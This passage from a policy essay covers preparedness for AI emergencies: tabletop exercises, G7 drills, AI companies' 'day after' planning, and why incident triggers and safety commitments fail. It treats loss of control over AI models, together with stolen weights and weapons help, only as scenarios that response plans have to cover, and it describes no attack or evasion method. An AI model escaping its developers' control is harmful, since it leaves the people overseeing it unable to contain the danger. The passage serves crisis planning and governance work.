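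The players wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis, and thought the United States had not done the thinking such a plan requires or built what it would need to carry one out. In some exercises they also worked backwards from the disaster to ask what could have prevented it, much as in a premortem. Smith and colleagues recorded what players said they needed but did not compare groups with and without a plan, so the exercises don't measure how much a plan would help.

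Governments have since started to rehearse, mostly for threats to finance. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) reports that a group of G7 cyber experts finished an exercise for the financial sector in May. In October, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risks in finance, according to Radiocor's *G7*. Japan's finance minister said afterwards that the G7 intended to hold drills on AI risks, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not announced a date.

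AI companies are also preparing for a catastrophic AI event and the political response to it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what would happen after such an event, and that many people in the industry expect a major one within six to 12 months. OpenAI said that it runs these exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would seek afterwards.

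That may be a realistic view of when laws pass. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, whoever has a draft ready will have a great deal of influence, so people outside the companies need their own drafts. Chatham House also recommends arrangements that international bodies can use without a new treaty, such as extending the Financial Stability Board's existing plans for coordinating in a crisis to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

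### Why triggers fail

A prepared plan takes effect only when someone decides that the emergency has begun. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should set off an emergency response. Without a threshold, the danger grows while people argue about whether to act.

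Some legal triggers are precise but come too late. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company can see that someone has taken the weights, but the harm would happen elsewhere, possibly months later. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report every case. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for stolen weights, for AI that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and for a developer's loss of control over its model.

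Other triggers depend on something nobody can measure. The European Union's AI Act includes "serious harm to a person's health" among its reporting conditions, but developers have no agreed way to tell when harm to a user has become serious. A trigger can also miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, including a wave of sexual deepfakes. Each image alone fell below the threshold, so the researchers caught the wave only by assessing the images together.

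When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, people who don't want to act can always ask for another test. A company can limit this problem by deciding in advance to treat doubt as a reason to act. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. This rule produces more false alarms, so it suits protections that a company can relax later.

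Even a clear trigger fails if nobody is bound to act on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not kept the promise. Anthropic did publish a framework, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. The law makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, but a company still writes much of its own framework, and the largest developers could easily afford the fine.

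Governments have a similar gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the companies' thresholds trigger action only from the companies themselves, while reporting laws assume that some official can verify a report, contain the danger and repair the damage. In their pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so lacking just one could make the response fail. Smaller weaknesses also add up. If a response depends on detecting the danger, reporting it, deciding to act and carrying out the decision, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole response works only 41 per cent of the time.

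Mengesha and colleagues would begin by choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators that agency could call on. Both steps require few resources, and an official who expects advanced AI in 2040 has almost as much reason to take them as one who expects it next year.
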